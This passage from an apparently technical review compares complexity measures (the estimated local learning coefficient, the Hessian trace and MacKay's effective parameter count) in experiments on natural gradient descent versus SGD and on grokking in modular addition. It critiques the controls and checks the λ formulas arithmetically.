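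Fully connected and convolutional networks of various sizes were trained on two sets of small greyscale images, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Natural gradient descent gave a higher estimated LLC and a higher Hessian trace than SGD. The estimated LLC fell when more of the identity matrix was added to the Fisher information matrix, which makes natural gradient descent more like SGD.

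Late in training, the estimated LLC levelled off for both methods while the Hessian trace continued to fall. This would happen if the large curvatures were shrinking but stayed well above the sampler's cut-off, because the trace would shrink in proportion while each of those directions still contributed about ½ to the estimated LLC. MacKay's count, N_eff, would level off for the same reason, so this disagreement is evidence against the trace but does not favour λ over N_eff.

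Saghir and colleagues also trained a network with SGD until its estimated LLC was stable, then continued training from the same weights with either SGD or natural gradient descent. The estimate often rose under natural gradient descent and stayed level or rose more slowly under SGD. To check whether longer steps caused the rise, they increased the learning rate of SGD from 0.0001 to 0.01, but the estimated LLC did not rise.

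This control is useful because it separates the direction of the steps from their length. But the training and validation losses fell sharply after the increase, so SGD was not close to a minimum when the estimate appeared stable. Comparing the two methods at equal training loss would be more informative than comparing them after the same number of epochs, especially since a classifier's curvature depends on how confident its predictions are.

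### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, predicts badly on new data for a long time, and then improves abruptly. Grokking is useful for comparing complexity measures because the function the network computes changes greatly while training accuracy hardly changes.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* tracked the estimated LLC and the Hessian trace in networks that learned addition modulo 53 (the remainder of a + b after division by 53). The networks had 1,024 hidden units that square their input. They used a squared-error loss, whose curvature does not shrink as the network becomes more confident, unlike that of cross-entropy. The researchers averaged results over 100 random seeds and estimated the trace with 100 random vectors.

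The estimated LLC and the trace both peaked before the network improved on new data, then fell as it improved. After the accuracy levelled off, the estimated LLC kept falling until it reached a plateau, while the trace began to rise. The article's explanation is that weight decay kept simplifying the network while the remaining directions became steeper.

That explanation is plausible, but MacKay's count, N_eff, might have followed the LLC here too. Suppose that, of ten directions with curvature 1, five increase to curvature 4 and the other five become flat. The trace rises from 10 to 20, but N_eff at z = 0.01 falls from 9.9 to 5.0. The divergence between the trace and the LLC therefore shows that total curvature is not a measure of complexity, but higher-order terms need not have caused it.

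The article also derives formulas for λ, but they do not explain the fall. The predicted λ for the final solution is K(3p − 1)/2, where p is the modulus and K is the number of hidden units. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, this is 80,896. For an early solution that memorizes the training data with frozen hidden weights, the predicted λ is at most pK/2, or 27,136. The prediction is therefore higher for the final solution, although the article describes grokking as a move to lower λ.

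The two values are not directly comparable because the early one omits any contribution from the hidden weights. According to the article, the final λ is lower if the solution uses fewer distinct hidden units. It would drop below 27,136 if the network used at most 343 of its 1,024 units.

The researchers tested the final formula by varying p and K, and the estimated LLC grew linearly with each. This is weak support because the number of weights, 3pK, also grows linearly with each, so a raw parameter count would have passed the same test. At p = 53, the formula's prediction for 2λ is 99.4 percent of the number of weights.

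Within a single run, the estimated LLC fell as the network improved on new data. Wider networks ended with higher estimates than narrower ones, but networks of every width learned to generalize.
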